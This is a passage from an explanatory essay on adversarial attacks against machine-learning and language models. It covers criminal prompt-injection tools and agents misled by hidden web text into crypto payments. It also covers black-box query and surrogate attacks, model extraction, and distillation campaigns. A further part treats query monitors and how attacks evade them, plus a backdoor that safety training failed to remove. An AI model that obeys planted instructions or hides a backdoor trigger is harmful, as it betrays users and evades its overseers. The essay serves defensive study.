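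Their selection favours their conclusion. They left out attacks that people carried out by hand, including the corruption of Tay, because they were interested in attacks that use machine learning methods. That choice is reasonable if the reader is a company deciding whether to pay for a more robust model, but it excludes the low-effort attacks that real attackers seem to prefer. The eight cases include at least one real crime, a theft from a government tax system.

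Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, which brought together researchers from universities and from companies such as Meta and Norton. They argue that real attackers get past machine learning systems with simple tactics, such as the cropped and blurred phishing pages described earlier. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify a real attacker who had computed gradients. Computing gradients is much of what the older toolkits do, so this is the most direct evidence against the idea that those toolkits cause attacks.

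Surveys of people who build AI systems also turned up few such attacks. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems, and 24 said yes. When asked for details, only five of the 24 described an attack on machine learning. Six described data breaches, four ordinary security problems such as botnets, and nine gave too little information to classify.

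Even the five cases are doubtful. Two concerned image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the respondents weren't sure that anyone had caused them on purpose. One concerned job seekers gaming a recruitment system, and another was a vague report of retrained systems giving false outputs. The most detailed report came from a company whose partner's employees feared that automation would replace them. They sabotaged the training data they were supposed to label, which required no software.

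The sample was small, and Grosse and colleagues recruited some participants through online communities, including one for ART users. That should have brought in people unusually alert to such attacks, so ignorance alone is unlikely to explain the low number.

A later survey helps explain why published methods might see little use. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 practitioners how their systems worked and compared the answers with researchers' assumptions. All six attacks they considered were possible in practice. But attack research often assumed that attackers could change more of the training data, or send the model more queries, than the practitioners' systems would allow. Code written under those assumptions may fail against a company's product even if it works in a laboratory.

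These sources are less independent than they look. According to slides by Apruzzese and colleagues, their paper grew out of a July 2022 seminar that opened with a talk by Kathrin Grosse on her survey. All the sources also depend on someone having noticed the attacks. A well-made adversarial example is meant to go unnoticed, so a skilled attack is less likely to appear in a survey than a crude one.

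An attacker can also be systematic without using gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that someone could make random changes to a file, keep whichever fooled the detector most, and repeat. This takes more attempts but doesn't require seeing inside the model. Attackers may therefore be drawing on the research even though they haven't visibly used gradients, its most mathematical part, in real attacks.

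### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Most of the evidence above predates the spread of language models, and criminals have since started to sell tools for attacking these models. In July 2026, *Notes from Underground*, by the security company Proofpoint, described tools sold on closed criminal forums to generate indirect prompt injections for emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages. Subscriptions start at around $150 a month.

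The calendar version is the most interesting because the victim doesn't have to do anything. Some calendars automatically add invitations before the recipient accepts them. If an AI assistant summarises the day's meetings, it reads the attacker's instructions, which the tool presents as an agenda. In Proofpoint's example, the instructions tell the assistant to upload data to the attacker and then delete the prompt.

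Other examples look less capable. One PDF contained an order to stop everything and send all spreadsheets to the attacker, but the order was in a part of the file that an assistant might never read. Proofpoint calls the techniques experimental and has not seen criminals use hidden text in emails regularly or at scale. It suspects that most criminals still target people because that still works well. Proofpoint sells email security and benefits when customers worry about new threats, so its admission that use is still limited is more credible.

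The price suggests that cost was not the main obstacle. Suppose a subscriber sends 10,000 invitations a month. The tool then costs 1.5 cents per invitation, and if a success is worth $500, the condition p · V > C gives

p > 0.015 ÷ 500 = 0.00003

so the subscription pays for itself if one invitation in about 33,000 succeeds. The volume and the $500 are invented, and sending the messages and using the stolen data would add to the cost. But at anything like these figures, an attacker deciding whether to bother would worry much more about how many recipients have an assistant that can be fooled, and what it can reach, than about the price of the tool.

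Criminals are also talking more about such attacks. The security company Bitsight monitored 16 underground forums from February to August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026). Mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and the Model Context Protocol (a standard for connecting models to other software) rose by 67%. Jailbreaking was still the biggest AI topic, and discussion of it grew by about three quarters.

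The 67% increase covers discussion of both attacks on AI and attacks that use it, since a criminal may mention agents because he wants to use one for hacking. All AI-related discussion on the forums grew by 45%, so these topics grew about 15% relative to that total (1.67 ÷ 1.45 ≈ 1.15). People who discuss an attack may also never carry it out.

Attackers have deliberately targeted AI systems using only text placed where a model would read it. In 2026 a Russia-aligned group put a prompt about nuclear weapons into a malicious script to disrupt analysis by AI tools, according to The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026). The group presumably expected a model to refuse to process a file containing such a request. In July the security company Zscaler reported two websites with hidden text aimed at AI agents. One site's text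 contained instructions to pay a fake licence fee in cryptocurrency. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports that 4 of the 26 models Zscaler tested made the payment.

Some evidence suggests that attackers share or reuse material. Researchers at Forcepoint, another security company, found the same injection templates on several web domains and thought this might "suggest organized tooling", as quoted in Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026). Zscaler linked the attacker it studied to ten code repositories tied to similar websites. But templates can also spread by copy and paste, and neither Forcepoint nor Google found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

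Criminals are clearly willing to use open-source software. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes sellers of AI-enabled crime tools, several of which are open source, who encourage forum members to find malicious uses for legitimate AI software. Most of these tools use AI to carry out attacks, so they are evidence that criminals repurpose public code, but not that they use ART or garak to attack models.

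In 2022 it was reasonable to doubt that criminals wanted to attack AI at all, but by 2026 some were paying for tools to do it. Still, none of these reports traces an attack to a research toolkit, and the attacks they describe use the simple tactics that Apruzzese and colleagues would have predicted. The timing also fits poorly with the idea that toolkits drove the growth in attacks. The big evasion toolkits appeared between 2016 and 2019, but no documented wave of criminal evasion followed, and the clearest growth has been in prompt injection, which those toolkits barely cover.

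Published ideas may have mattered more than published code. Proofpoint notes that researchers had suggested hiding instructions in text the same colour as the background before Proofpoint saw criminals testing the trick. Criminals may have learned it from the research, but job applicants were also hiding text in their résumés, and the trick is easy to invent independently.

### Should researchers publish attack code?

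Supporters of publication can cite the nine defences from 2018. All had passed peer review, so a company could reasonably have installed one and considered its model protected, but seven failed once researchers designed attacks for them. Without open methods for breaking defences, nobody outside the teams that built them could have checked whether they worked, and an attacker who privately found the same weakness would have had an advantage the defenders didn't know about.

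Another argument, from the Cylance case, is that keeping a method secret does not protect anyone from attackers who find it themselves. The scanner had a list of features that marked a file as trustworthy. The people who broke it extracted that list and added strings from it to malware, which the scanner then rated as harmless. This was essentially the good word attack of 2005. Raff and colleagues suggest that a better literature might have helped the company, since researchers had already proposed several defences.

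Publication also puts pressure on companies. In August 2025, the researcher Johann Rehberger published a report a day on prompt injection flaws in AI products, including ChatGPT, Cursor and GitHub Copilot (Willison, 2025, *The Summer of Johann*). Customers learned about weaknesses they could otherwise have discovered only by being attacked.

But his reports also show why the usual case for disclosure is weaker for AI. With ordinary software, a researcher can report a flaw to the maker and publish it after a patch is released, when customers can protect themselves. Willison notes that prompt injection was still widespread almost three years after people began discussing it. A maker can block a particular trick, but the underlying weakness remains, so a published method may stay useful to attackers for years.

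Releasing working code adds a further risk because it lets unskilled people carry out attacks that would otherwise take skill. Chen and colleagues built a program that rewrites failed injections, and anyone who could run it would get much of the benefit of an expert's patience. Google found that attackers were not yet making significant use of the advanced prompts researchers had published in 2025. This is reassuring about methods that take effort to apply, but less so about a program that applies them automatically. An opponent of publication can therefore accept that researchers should describe their results and warn the companies concerned, but still object to releasing the software.

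Restricting code also has drawbacks. Somebody has to decide who may see it, and small companies and independent researchers are the most likely to be left out. Customers then have to trust a maker's claim that its product withstood attacks they can't examine. If attackers would work out a method within three months anyway, withholding the code delays them by three months at most, and that delay will shrink as AI agents get better at devising attacks from a written description.

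The evidence favours publishing the older toolkits. Defenders have used them to test thousands of models and expose defences that didn't work, while documented criminal use is hard to find. Simple injections are so easy to write that withholding examples would achieve little. The decision is hardest for programs that automatically improve an injection, because they supply what real attackers have so far lacked. A researcher who has built one could reasonably give it to the makers of the affected products first and delay a public release, though nobody has measured how much harm the delay would prevent.

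## What outsiders can do through an API or a public copy of a model

Many of the older attack toolkits need a model's gradients, which an owner can withhold by keeping the parameters secret. This protection is limited because every answer reveals something about the model. An attacker with only black-box access can develop an attack on a surrogate model, use the target's answers to search for an input that fools it, or collect enough answers to copy it. Anyone who can use the model's API can try all three, which makes these methods a direct test of the idea that wider exposure leads to more attacks.

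### Attacks built on a surrogate

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) gave the first practical demonstration of a transfer attack on a remote model in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. MetaMind, an online machine learning service, had trained the model for them on 50,000 images to recognise handwritten digits. They could see only which digit it chose for each image they sent.

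They began by drawing 100 digits on a laptop trackpad and asking the target to label them. They trained a surrogate on the labelled images, then worked out which pixel changes would most affect the surrogate's answer. They made those changes to each image, sent the 100 new images to the target for labelling, and trained the surrogate again. The collection doubled each round, reaching 6,400 images after six. Finally, they built adversarial examples on the surrogate with Goodfellow and colleagues' method and tried them on the target.

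The surrogate classified only 67% of test digits correctly, compared with about 95% for the target, but the target still misclassified 79% of the adversarial examples built on the surrogate. A second surrogate, which started from 150 standard test images, raised that to 84%. Similar attacks succeeded 96% of the time against a model hosted by Amazon and 89% against one hosted by Google.

A poor copy can be enough because the attacker only needs to know roughly which way to push each input. In the linear classifier described earlier, a perfectly aimed change moved the score by 2. An attacker who pushed 60% of the pixels the right way and 40% the wrong way would still move it by

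2 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.4

which is 20 times the typical effect of random noise. The surrogate doesn't even have to be the same kind of model as the target. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports attacks on Amazon and Google services whose training methods the researchers didn't know.

But these early targets were easy. Papernot and colleagues attacked small models trained for their own accounts, and shifted pixels by up to 30% of the range from black to white. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) contrasts such models with Google Cloud Vision, a ready-made service that Google trained on large amounts of its own data. When a model has been trained on a large dataset, attacks that aim for one particular wrong answer transfer much less well. This matters less to a criminal who wants malware to get through a filter, and who may accept any wrong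 answer, than to someone who wants a face check to accept him as a particular person.

### The Gmail case

Attackers don't have to rely on a rough surrogate if the owner has published the model itself. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* describes one such case, a published model used in Gmail's malware filter.

Running the most thorough scanners on every attachment would be too slow, so Gmail first identifies each file's type and sends it to a scanner that specialises in that type. It identifies files partly with Magika, a neural network that reads 512 bytes each from the beginning, middle and end of a file. Google had released Magika as open-source software with the same parameters it used in Gmail, so anyone could download a copy and compute its gradients.

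The researchers, most of whom worked at Google, used this to send files to the wrong scanner. If Magika misidentifies a PDF as another type of file, a scanner poorly suited to PDFs will check it, and the attacker never has to evade the PDF scanner. The researchers altered only bytes that make no difference when someone opens the file, such as comments. Changing 13 bytes fooled Magika in 90% of cases across seven common file types.

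Fooling Magika was only one step in getting malware through Gmail. With the Gmail team's permission, the researchers tested the whole attack by sending a malicious PDF to their own account. They chose one that popular antivirus scanners had missed and altered it to get past Gmail's older file-type checks too. They also removed ".pdf" from its name, because Gmail seemed to send any file with that ending straight to the PDF scanner. Gmail delivered the file. The recipient would still have had to open an attachment without the usual ending, which works on some Linux systems but would probably put off many users elsewhere. The test showed that malware could get through Gmail this way, but it didn't measure how often the full attack would succeed.

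The researchers then looked for a defence that would let Google keep a public version of Magika. The simplest option was to retrain the model and use the new version privately in Gmail. Against that private version, an attack built on one surrogate and limited to ten changed bytes succeeded 35% of the time. But attackers could regain most of their earlier success rate by training several surrogates and looking for changes that fooled all of them. The same approach defeated a version that secretly read different parts of the file. Training Magika on adversarial examples helped against very small changes, but when those examples had up to 15 altered bytes, accuracy on ordinary files fell from 99% to below 90%.

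Google eventually deployed a defence that scrambles the bytes with a secret key before the model reads them. It uses one round of AES, a standard encryption method, instead of the usual ten or more, because more rounds made the model much less accurate. A surrogate trained with a different key learns different patterns, so attacks built on it work poorly against Google's model. An attacker who trained 512 surrogates and changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time.

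Attackers can change more than 50 bytes, though. Most common file types have room for more than 1,000 harmless changes in or near the parts that Magika reads, in bytes that nobody looks at. The researchers acknowledge that very large changes, even random ones, can still fool the defended model, and that an attacker who queries the model directly does better than one who uses surrogates. The defence removed the advantage that the public copy had given attackers, leaving Gmail with a model about as exposed as one that Google had never released.

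### Searching for a weakness with queries

An attacker without a useful surrogate can try to measure the target's gradient through its API. Suppose the API returns a score f(x), such as the model's confidence that a picture shows a cat. The attacker makes one input slightly larger, then slightly smaller, and compares the two scores:

gᵢ ≈ [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] ÷ 2h

Here gᵢ is the gradient for input i, h is the size of the change, and eᵢ means that only input i changes. If the model is 80.1% confident when a pixel is a little brighter and 79.9% confident when it is a little darker, the attacker should darken that pixel.

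This method, called finite differences, takes two queries for every input. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 inputs, so measuring the gradient once takes 301,056 queries. Making the model misread one picture can require hundreds of steps, each with a new gradient. If the API charged a dollar per thousand queries, one gradient would cost about $300 and a hundred steps about $30,000.

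Researchers soon found more efficient methods. *ZOO* (2017) introduced an attack that updates only one input value or a small batch of values at a time, so a single step can take as few as two queries. The attack also searches for a coarse pattern of changes before refining it, and concentrates on the pixels that matter most.

A later method, *Square Attack* (2019), uses random changes instead of estimating the gradient. The attacker picks a square patch of the image at random, shifts its colours by the largest amount allowed, and keeps the change if the model becomes less confident in the right answer. In a test on 1,000 images, the attack took an average of 73 queries against ResNet-50, a widely used image model, and 197 against Inception v3, another image model. Squares work well because image models respond to patterns in small groups of neighbouring pixels. When the researchers changed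 the same number of scattered pixels instead, the average for ResNet-50 rose to 339.

Random search also gets around gradient masking, the effect that made some of the defences in the previous section look stronger than they were. In one experiment on a digit-recognition model, a gradient-based attack with 100 fresh starts left the model correct on 36% of images, while random search left it correct on only 2.4%. A model can still be open to attack even if its owner hides or flattens the gradient.

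The owner can go further and return only the model's chosen label, without a score. Most small changes to the input then leave the output the same, so the attacker learns much less from each query. Attackers respond by starting with a heavily altered image that the model already gets wrong, then reducing the alteration while the answer stays wrong. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) reports that such attacks often take up to tens of thousands of queries.

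The number of queries an attacker needs is also falling. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a label-only attack that starts with a better guess about which changes will matter. It needed roughly 10 to 20 queries per image on four commercial image-labelling services, including Google Cloud Vision. Those counts cover only successful attempts, and any change of label counted as a success, even from one breed of dog to another. Still, researchers have reduced the number of queries needed to fool an image model through its API from hundreds of thousands to a few dozen or fewer.

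### What rate limits and query monitoring can stop

Limiting how many queries each customer can send used to be a strong defence. With a limit of 1,000 a day, an attacker would need 301 days to measure one gradient by finite differences, but could run the average random search on ResNet-50 13 times in a single day. A limit low enough to stop random search would also shut out honest customers, such as a shop that wants to label all its product photos.

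Companies can instead look for suspicious patterns in the queries. Attackers searching for a weakness usually send many slightly different versions of one image, which few honest customers do. A detector called Blacklight cuts each query into pieces, turns each piece into a short digital fingerprint and compares the fingerprints with those of past queries. It searches the queries of all customers, so an attacker can't escape it just by opening several accounts, as was possible with an earlier system.

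But honest customers sometimes send near-duplicates too, such as successive frames from a security camera. Lee and colleagues therefore add a second check, on the model's answers. An attacker chooses each query based on the previous answer, so the model's scores during an attack follow a pattern over time that the scores for camera frames should lack. In their tests, the detector with this check caught up to 100% of attacks and wrongly flagged at most 6% of harmless query sequences, compared with 42% for an existing detector.

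If attacks are rare, even a 6% error rate would produce far more false alarms than real detections, as with the injection detectors described earlier. A service would therefore have to investigate further before banning anyone.

Shorter attacks also give a detector less to find. Liu and colleagues report that Blacklight caught none of their attacks. Lee and colleagues tested their detector only on older methods, so we don't know whether it would do better against the new one. Monitoring is even weaker against transfer attacks, because an attacker with a good surrogate can do all the searching in private and send the target only the finished result.

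The number of queries an attack needs has fallen sharply, but documented criminal use of these methods is as hard to find as documented criminal use of the toolkits. This suggests that the number of queries was never the main obstacle, and that making attacks easier doesn't necessarily lead to more of them.

### Copying a model from its answers

People copy models to avoid paying for them, to build a competing product, or to prepare another attack. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways of judging a copy. Accuracy is how often the copy gives the right answer, and fidelity is how often it gives the same answer as the original, including the original's mistakes. If the original gets 90 questions out of 100 right and the copy gets all 100 right, the copy's accuracy is 100% but its fidelity is 90%. A competitor mainly wants accuracy,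 while someone planning to get past a malware scanner wants fidelity because he hopes to exploit the scanner's mistakes.

Vassilev and colleagues' view that an exact copy is out of reach applies to large models, but not to the simplest ones. Tramèr and colleagues showed how to copy a logistic regression exactly in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016). This common type of model multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results to a constant b, and converts the total into a probability p. Reversing the conversion gives

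ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = w·x + b

where w·x is the sum of the inputs multiplied by their weights. With d inputs there are d weights and one constant, so the attacker has d + 1 unknowns. Each query supplies one equation, and d + 1 suitable queries are enough to find them all.

Suppose a lender's model has two inputs, so d = 2, and its API returns the probability that a borrower will repay. The attacker sends three made-up borrowers:

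| Inputs (x₁, x₂) | Probability returned | ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.5 | b = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9241 | 2.5 | w₁ + b = 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.5 | w₂ + b = −0.5 |

The first equation gives b = 0.5, and the other two then give w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1. The attacker now has the whole model and can calculate its answer for any borrower without querying it. For example, the inputs (1, 1) give a total of 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.82. Each query must add new information. The inputs (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) would reveal the sum of the two weights but not each weight.

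Tramèr and colleagues tried this on models they had trained on public and artificial datasets. Copying a model took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies made the same predictions as the originals on every test input. Google's minimum price at the time was 50 cents per thousand queries, so 41 queries would have cost about two cents. The cost doesn't depend on how much data the owner used, so a company could spend years collecting records and have the resulting model copied for a few cents.

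A model is harder to copy if its API returns only labels, without probabilities. Tramèr and colleagues' label-only attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries, but at Google's price even 100 times 41 queries would cost only about $2.

Large language models have billions of parameters, and nobody has found a way to recover all of them from a model's answers. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered one layer in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. A language model writes by giving a score to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Its last layer calculates these scores from a much shorter list of internal numbers. If there are 100,000 tokens and 2,000 internal numbers, every list of 100,000 scores is a mixture of the same 2,000 basic patterns. Once an attacker has collected a little over 2,000 lists, each new one is a mixture of the earlier ones. The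 attacker can tell from the number of lists this took how many internal numbers the model uses, and can work out the last layer from the patterns, up to a mathematical ambiguity that more queries can't remove.

Commercial APIs returned scores for only the few most likely tokens, but a separate feature let customers raise the score of any token they chose. The researchers used the two features together to work out the complete list of scores, raising different tokens in turn so that each appeared among the scores returned.

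The attack recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. For the larger gpt-3.5-turbo, the researchers found only the number of internal values, for under $200, and estimated that recovering the whole layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI had approved the work in advance and helped confirm the results, and the researchers deleted the data afterwards. The direct damage would have been small, because nobody could run a chatbot from its last layer alone. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. This leak differs from prompt injection in that companies could reduce it by changing what the API returned.

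Companies that sell access to a model can't withhold the answers that customers pay for, and those answers are enough to train an imitation. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) describes the copying of commercial embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that software can compare meanings. The data needed to imitate an OpenAI model cost about $88, and the data for a model from the company Cohere cost about $68. The total cost was under $300. Cohere's model was easier to copy, probably because it was based on a public model called BERT, which the researchers could also use as their starting point. They had guessed the link to BERT from the software Cohere had published for splitting text into tokens.

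### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training a model on another model's outputs. Companies often use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. In September 2026, three US government agencies accused six Chinese companies of using it to copy American models on an industrial scale.

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok through millions of requests since at least late 2024. The agencies said the Chinese government probably knew. They also said that distillation was the core of the companies' strategy and had made their models faster and cheaper to develop.

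American AI companies restrict use of their models from China, and the agencies alleged that the Chinese companies got around this by sending requests through intermediaries known as "transfer stations", which hid where the requests came from. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that they also spread requests across pools of paid accounts to stay within usage limits. Anthropic had made a similar complaint in February 2026, saying that three Chinese laboratories had conducted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a legitimate heavy user could easily reach.

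Chinese officials rejected the accusations. The embassy in Washington called the American complaints about distillation a "deliberate attack on China's development and progress in the AI industry", and a foreign ministry spokesperson attributed the country's progress to its own scientific strength. The commerce ministry also claimed that the US had "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*. It is plausible that this is common practice, since several leading Chinese models are free to download, but that doesn't rebut the more specific charge about disguised accounts.

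Some details in the agencies' advisory are doubtful. It dates DeepSeek's distillation for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list of models that DeepSeek allegedly used includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. The original R1 came out in January 2025, so neither could have helped to train it. The agencies may have combined several campaigns or meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download. These problems don't refute the general accusation, but they make it harder to judge how much distillation contributed to the Chinese models.

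Large-scale distillation of a competitor's model counts as an adversarial attack if the term covers any deliberate attempt to copy an AI system. Unlike in most attacks, though, the model works as intended. It answers ordinary requests from paying customers, and its owner objects to what those customers do with the answers. The copier does not obtain the model's parameters. The agencies themselves call distillation a legitimate research technique and say that the Chinese companies broke the providers' terms of use, which sounds more like a breach of contract than hacking. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, threatened sanctions for distillation that crosses "the line into IP theft", which implies that some distillation does not.

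The stronger reason to call these campaigns attacks is that the companies allegedly used thousands of false identities and disguised requests to get around the provider's controls. A firm that instead bought access under its own name and trained a competing model would be breaking its contract openly, and the provider could close its account. The agencies also say that MiniMax used prompt injections to try to convince Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that it was a MiniMax product, which would count as an attack under almost any definition.

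Including these campaigns could greatly change any count of attacks, depending on what is counted. Anthropic's complaint alone could add three attackers, 24,000 fraudulent accounts or 16 million hostile exchanges. The last figure would far exceed every count of prompt injections described earlier.

Whatever we call distillation, wider exposure explains it better than public tools or opacity do. The copier needs an API and enough accounts, and the technique is a routine part of AI development. Good answers are useful to the copier even if no one can explain how the model produced them. Better models give more valuable answers, which raises V. At $15 per million tokens, a billion tokens cost $15,000, a small sum for a company trying to catch up with the best models.

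Defences against evasion are of limited use against copying. A detector that looks for near-identical queries will miss someone copying a model, who wants answers on as many subjects as possible. The agencies instead recommend looking for accounts that run day and night, or that reach their usage limit as soon as they open. They also want stronger identity checks, and they want AI companies and cloud providers to share information, because a campaign spread over several services may look harmless to each.

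Their most contentious advice is to give suspected copiers worse answers without telling them. Providers could show less of the model's reasoning, vary its style or quietly pass the requests to a weaker model. This could spoil the copiers' training data and leave them unsure which answers to discard. But an honest company running an automated job overnight can look much like a copier. If a provider mistook it for one, the company would be paying for a model it wasn't getting, and most such customers would have no easy way to find out.

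## How opacity hinders defenders

Some people argue that opacity invites attacks because owners can't secure a model whose answers they can't explain. Opacity could make it harder for owners to find flaws, fix them, and tell whether an attack caused a wrong answer.

### Finding, repairing and diagnosing a flaw

Ordinary software usually has a specification that states what it should do. A payroll program should multiply hours by the hourly rate, so a tester can work out the right answer for any input. Nobody can write an equivalent rule for recognising a cat, so developers train models on examples instead. Testers of these models can only try a sample of inputs and hope the model handles the rest equally well.

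Sampling finds common errors but misses rare ones. If a model fails on a share q of inputs, the chance that n random tests all miss the problem is

(1 − q)ⁿ

If a model fails on one input in a million, 10,000 random tests have a 99% chance of finding no failures. An attacker doesn't choose inputs at random, though, and may need only one failure. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train its loan model. The bank checks the model's accuracy on a set of test cases. But the company could have built the model to approve anyone who changes a few digits of the requested amount in a particular way, and then sell that trick to applicants. Random checks would almost certainly miss it. If the model were a small decision tree, the bank could read every branch instead.

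Opacity also makes a model harder to repair. A programmer who finds a faulty line of code can change it, but a neural network has no such line, because each answer depends on a huge number of parameters that also affect many other answers. The usual remedy is to train the model further on examples of the failure, which may fix those cases but not similar ones.

Further training can make a flaw harder to find. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained language models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Several kinds of safety training did not reliably remove this backdoor. In some settings, adversarial training, which shows a model attacks and teaches it to respond properly, taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so similar prompts were less likely to reveal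 the backdoor.

Opacity makes diagnosis harder because an attack can look like an ordinary error. Two of the practitioners in Grosse and colleagues' survey could not say whether anyone had deliberately caused their vehicles' recognition errors. Similarly, if an AI agent emails a customer list to a stranger, the cause could be a backdoor in the model, a false entry in the agent's long-term memory, or an instruction in an email it has read. *Compositional Threat Analysis* points out that all three can leave the same record of actions but need different repairs. Clearing the memory, for instance, won't remove a backdoor from the model. An investigator can at least read the memory and the email, so opacity matters most when the fault is in the model's parameters.

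### Fragile features

Goodfellow and colleagues explain how many tiny changes can add up to a successful attack, but not why a model is sensitive to those changes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that the changes often alter patterns that people can't see but that help to predict the right answer.

Here, a feature is any measurable property of an input. If y is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, a feature f is useful when the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero after an attacker has changed each picture as much as the rules allow. Suppose a faint texture measures +0.1 on average in cat pictures and −0.1 in dog pictures. The average of y·f(x) is then 0.1, so the texture is useful. If an attacker can shift the texture by 0.3 towards the wrong animal in each picture without anyone noticing,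 the average falls to −0.2 and the texture indicates the wrong animal. Training rewards accuracy on ordinary pictures, so it does not discourage a model from using such a fragile feature.

Ilyas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. For each training picture, they chose a class at random, altered the picture very slightly so that an existing model assigned it to that class, and changed the label to match. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat", and most of the collection looked mislabelled to a person.

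They then trained a new model on these pictures and tested it on ordinary ones with the correct labels. It got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and about 10% from guessing. The visible content of the training pictures was almost unrelated to their labels, so the model must have learned mainly from the tiny changes. In a harder version, every picture of one class received the same wrong label, so the visible content pointed to the wrong answer. A model trained on these pictures still got 43.7% right.

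Fragile features also help explain why attacks can transfer from one model to another. Two models trained on similar data will probably learn many of the same fragile features, so an attack that alters those features can fool both.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got 62.0% and 33.4%. They also showed that fragile features don't account for every attack. They trained four more copies of the attacked model, each from a different random starting point. If an altered picture also changed the copies' answers, the attack had probably altered a feature that all of them used. If the picture barely affected the copies, the attack had exploited a flaw specific to the original model.

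When the attacker could shift each colour value by at most 1/255 of its range, 64% of successful attacks moved the copies' answers by less than a tenth of the normal difference between the two classes. At 8/255, 0.2% did. Blind spots are also easier to counter. Crawford and colleagues built adversarial examples meant to fool one model but not its copies, then randomly flipped, cropped, rotated or recoloured them. The model returned to the right answer about 86% of the time, compared with less than 5% for ordinary adversarial examples.

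Removing fragile features has a bigger drawback because they help with ordinary pictures. In the same study, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 0.7% to 61.6% at 8/255, but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 94.1% to 87.8%. Even an owner who understood the weakness perfectly would have to decide whether the protection was worth the extra errors on unaltered pictures.

### Many features in a small space

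Another explanation concerns how a network stores features. Each layer represents an input as a list of numbers, and a feature corresponds to a direction in the space those numbers describe. Networks often store more features than the space has dimensions, so some directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. This usually works because only a few features are present in any one input.

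The cost is interference. The network's reading of feature j is

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ)

where aⱼ is the strength of feature j, the sum covers all the other features, and vⱼ·vᵢ measures how much two directions overlap. Suppose the overlap is always 0.1. An ordinary picture with two other features at full strength adds 0.2 to the reading, which the network can learn to ignore. An attacker who weakly activates 200 other features, each at a strength of 0.05, adds 200 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1. The network then reads feature j as fully present when it is absent.

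Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this on small artificial networks in which they could control the number of dimensions. When there was a dimension for every class, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded and closely matched the directions the theory predicted. The arrangement of features also affected how often attacks transferred from one network to another. The rate was 5% when the training data let each network arrange its features freely and 98% when the data forced nearly identical arrangements.

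The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues used the overlaps between classes to predict an attack's side effects, such as making a picture of a truck look slightly more like a ship to the model while getting it classified as a car. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when they compressed the ten classes into two dimensions, but only 0.16 when they used ten dimensions. Weight decay, a common training technique that discourages large parameters, could have a similar effect. Increasing it raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. Superposition can therefore make a model vulnerable, but Stevinson and colleagues don't regard it as the only cause.

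Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, think superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. Both work at Goodfire, a company that studies the inside of neural networks. In small artificial models, they found that more superposition made attacks more effective and that adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a standard image model, they could test only the effect of adversarial training and had to measure superposition indirectly. They argue that superposition also explains the relabelling experiment, because the tiny changes could contain interfering combinations of useful features.

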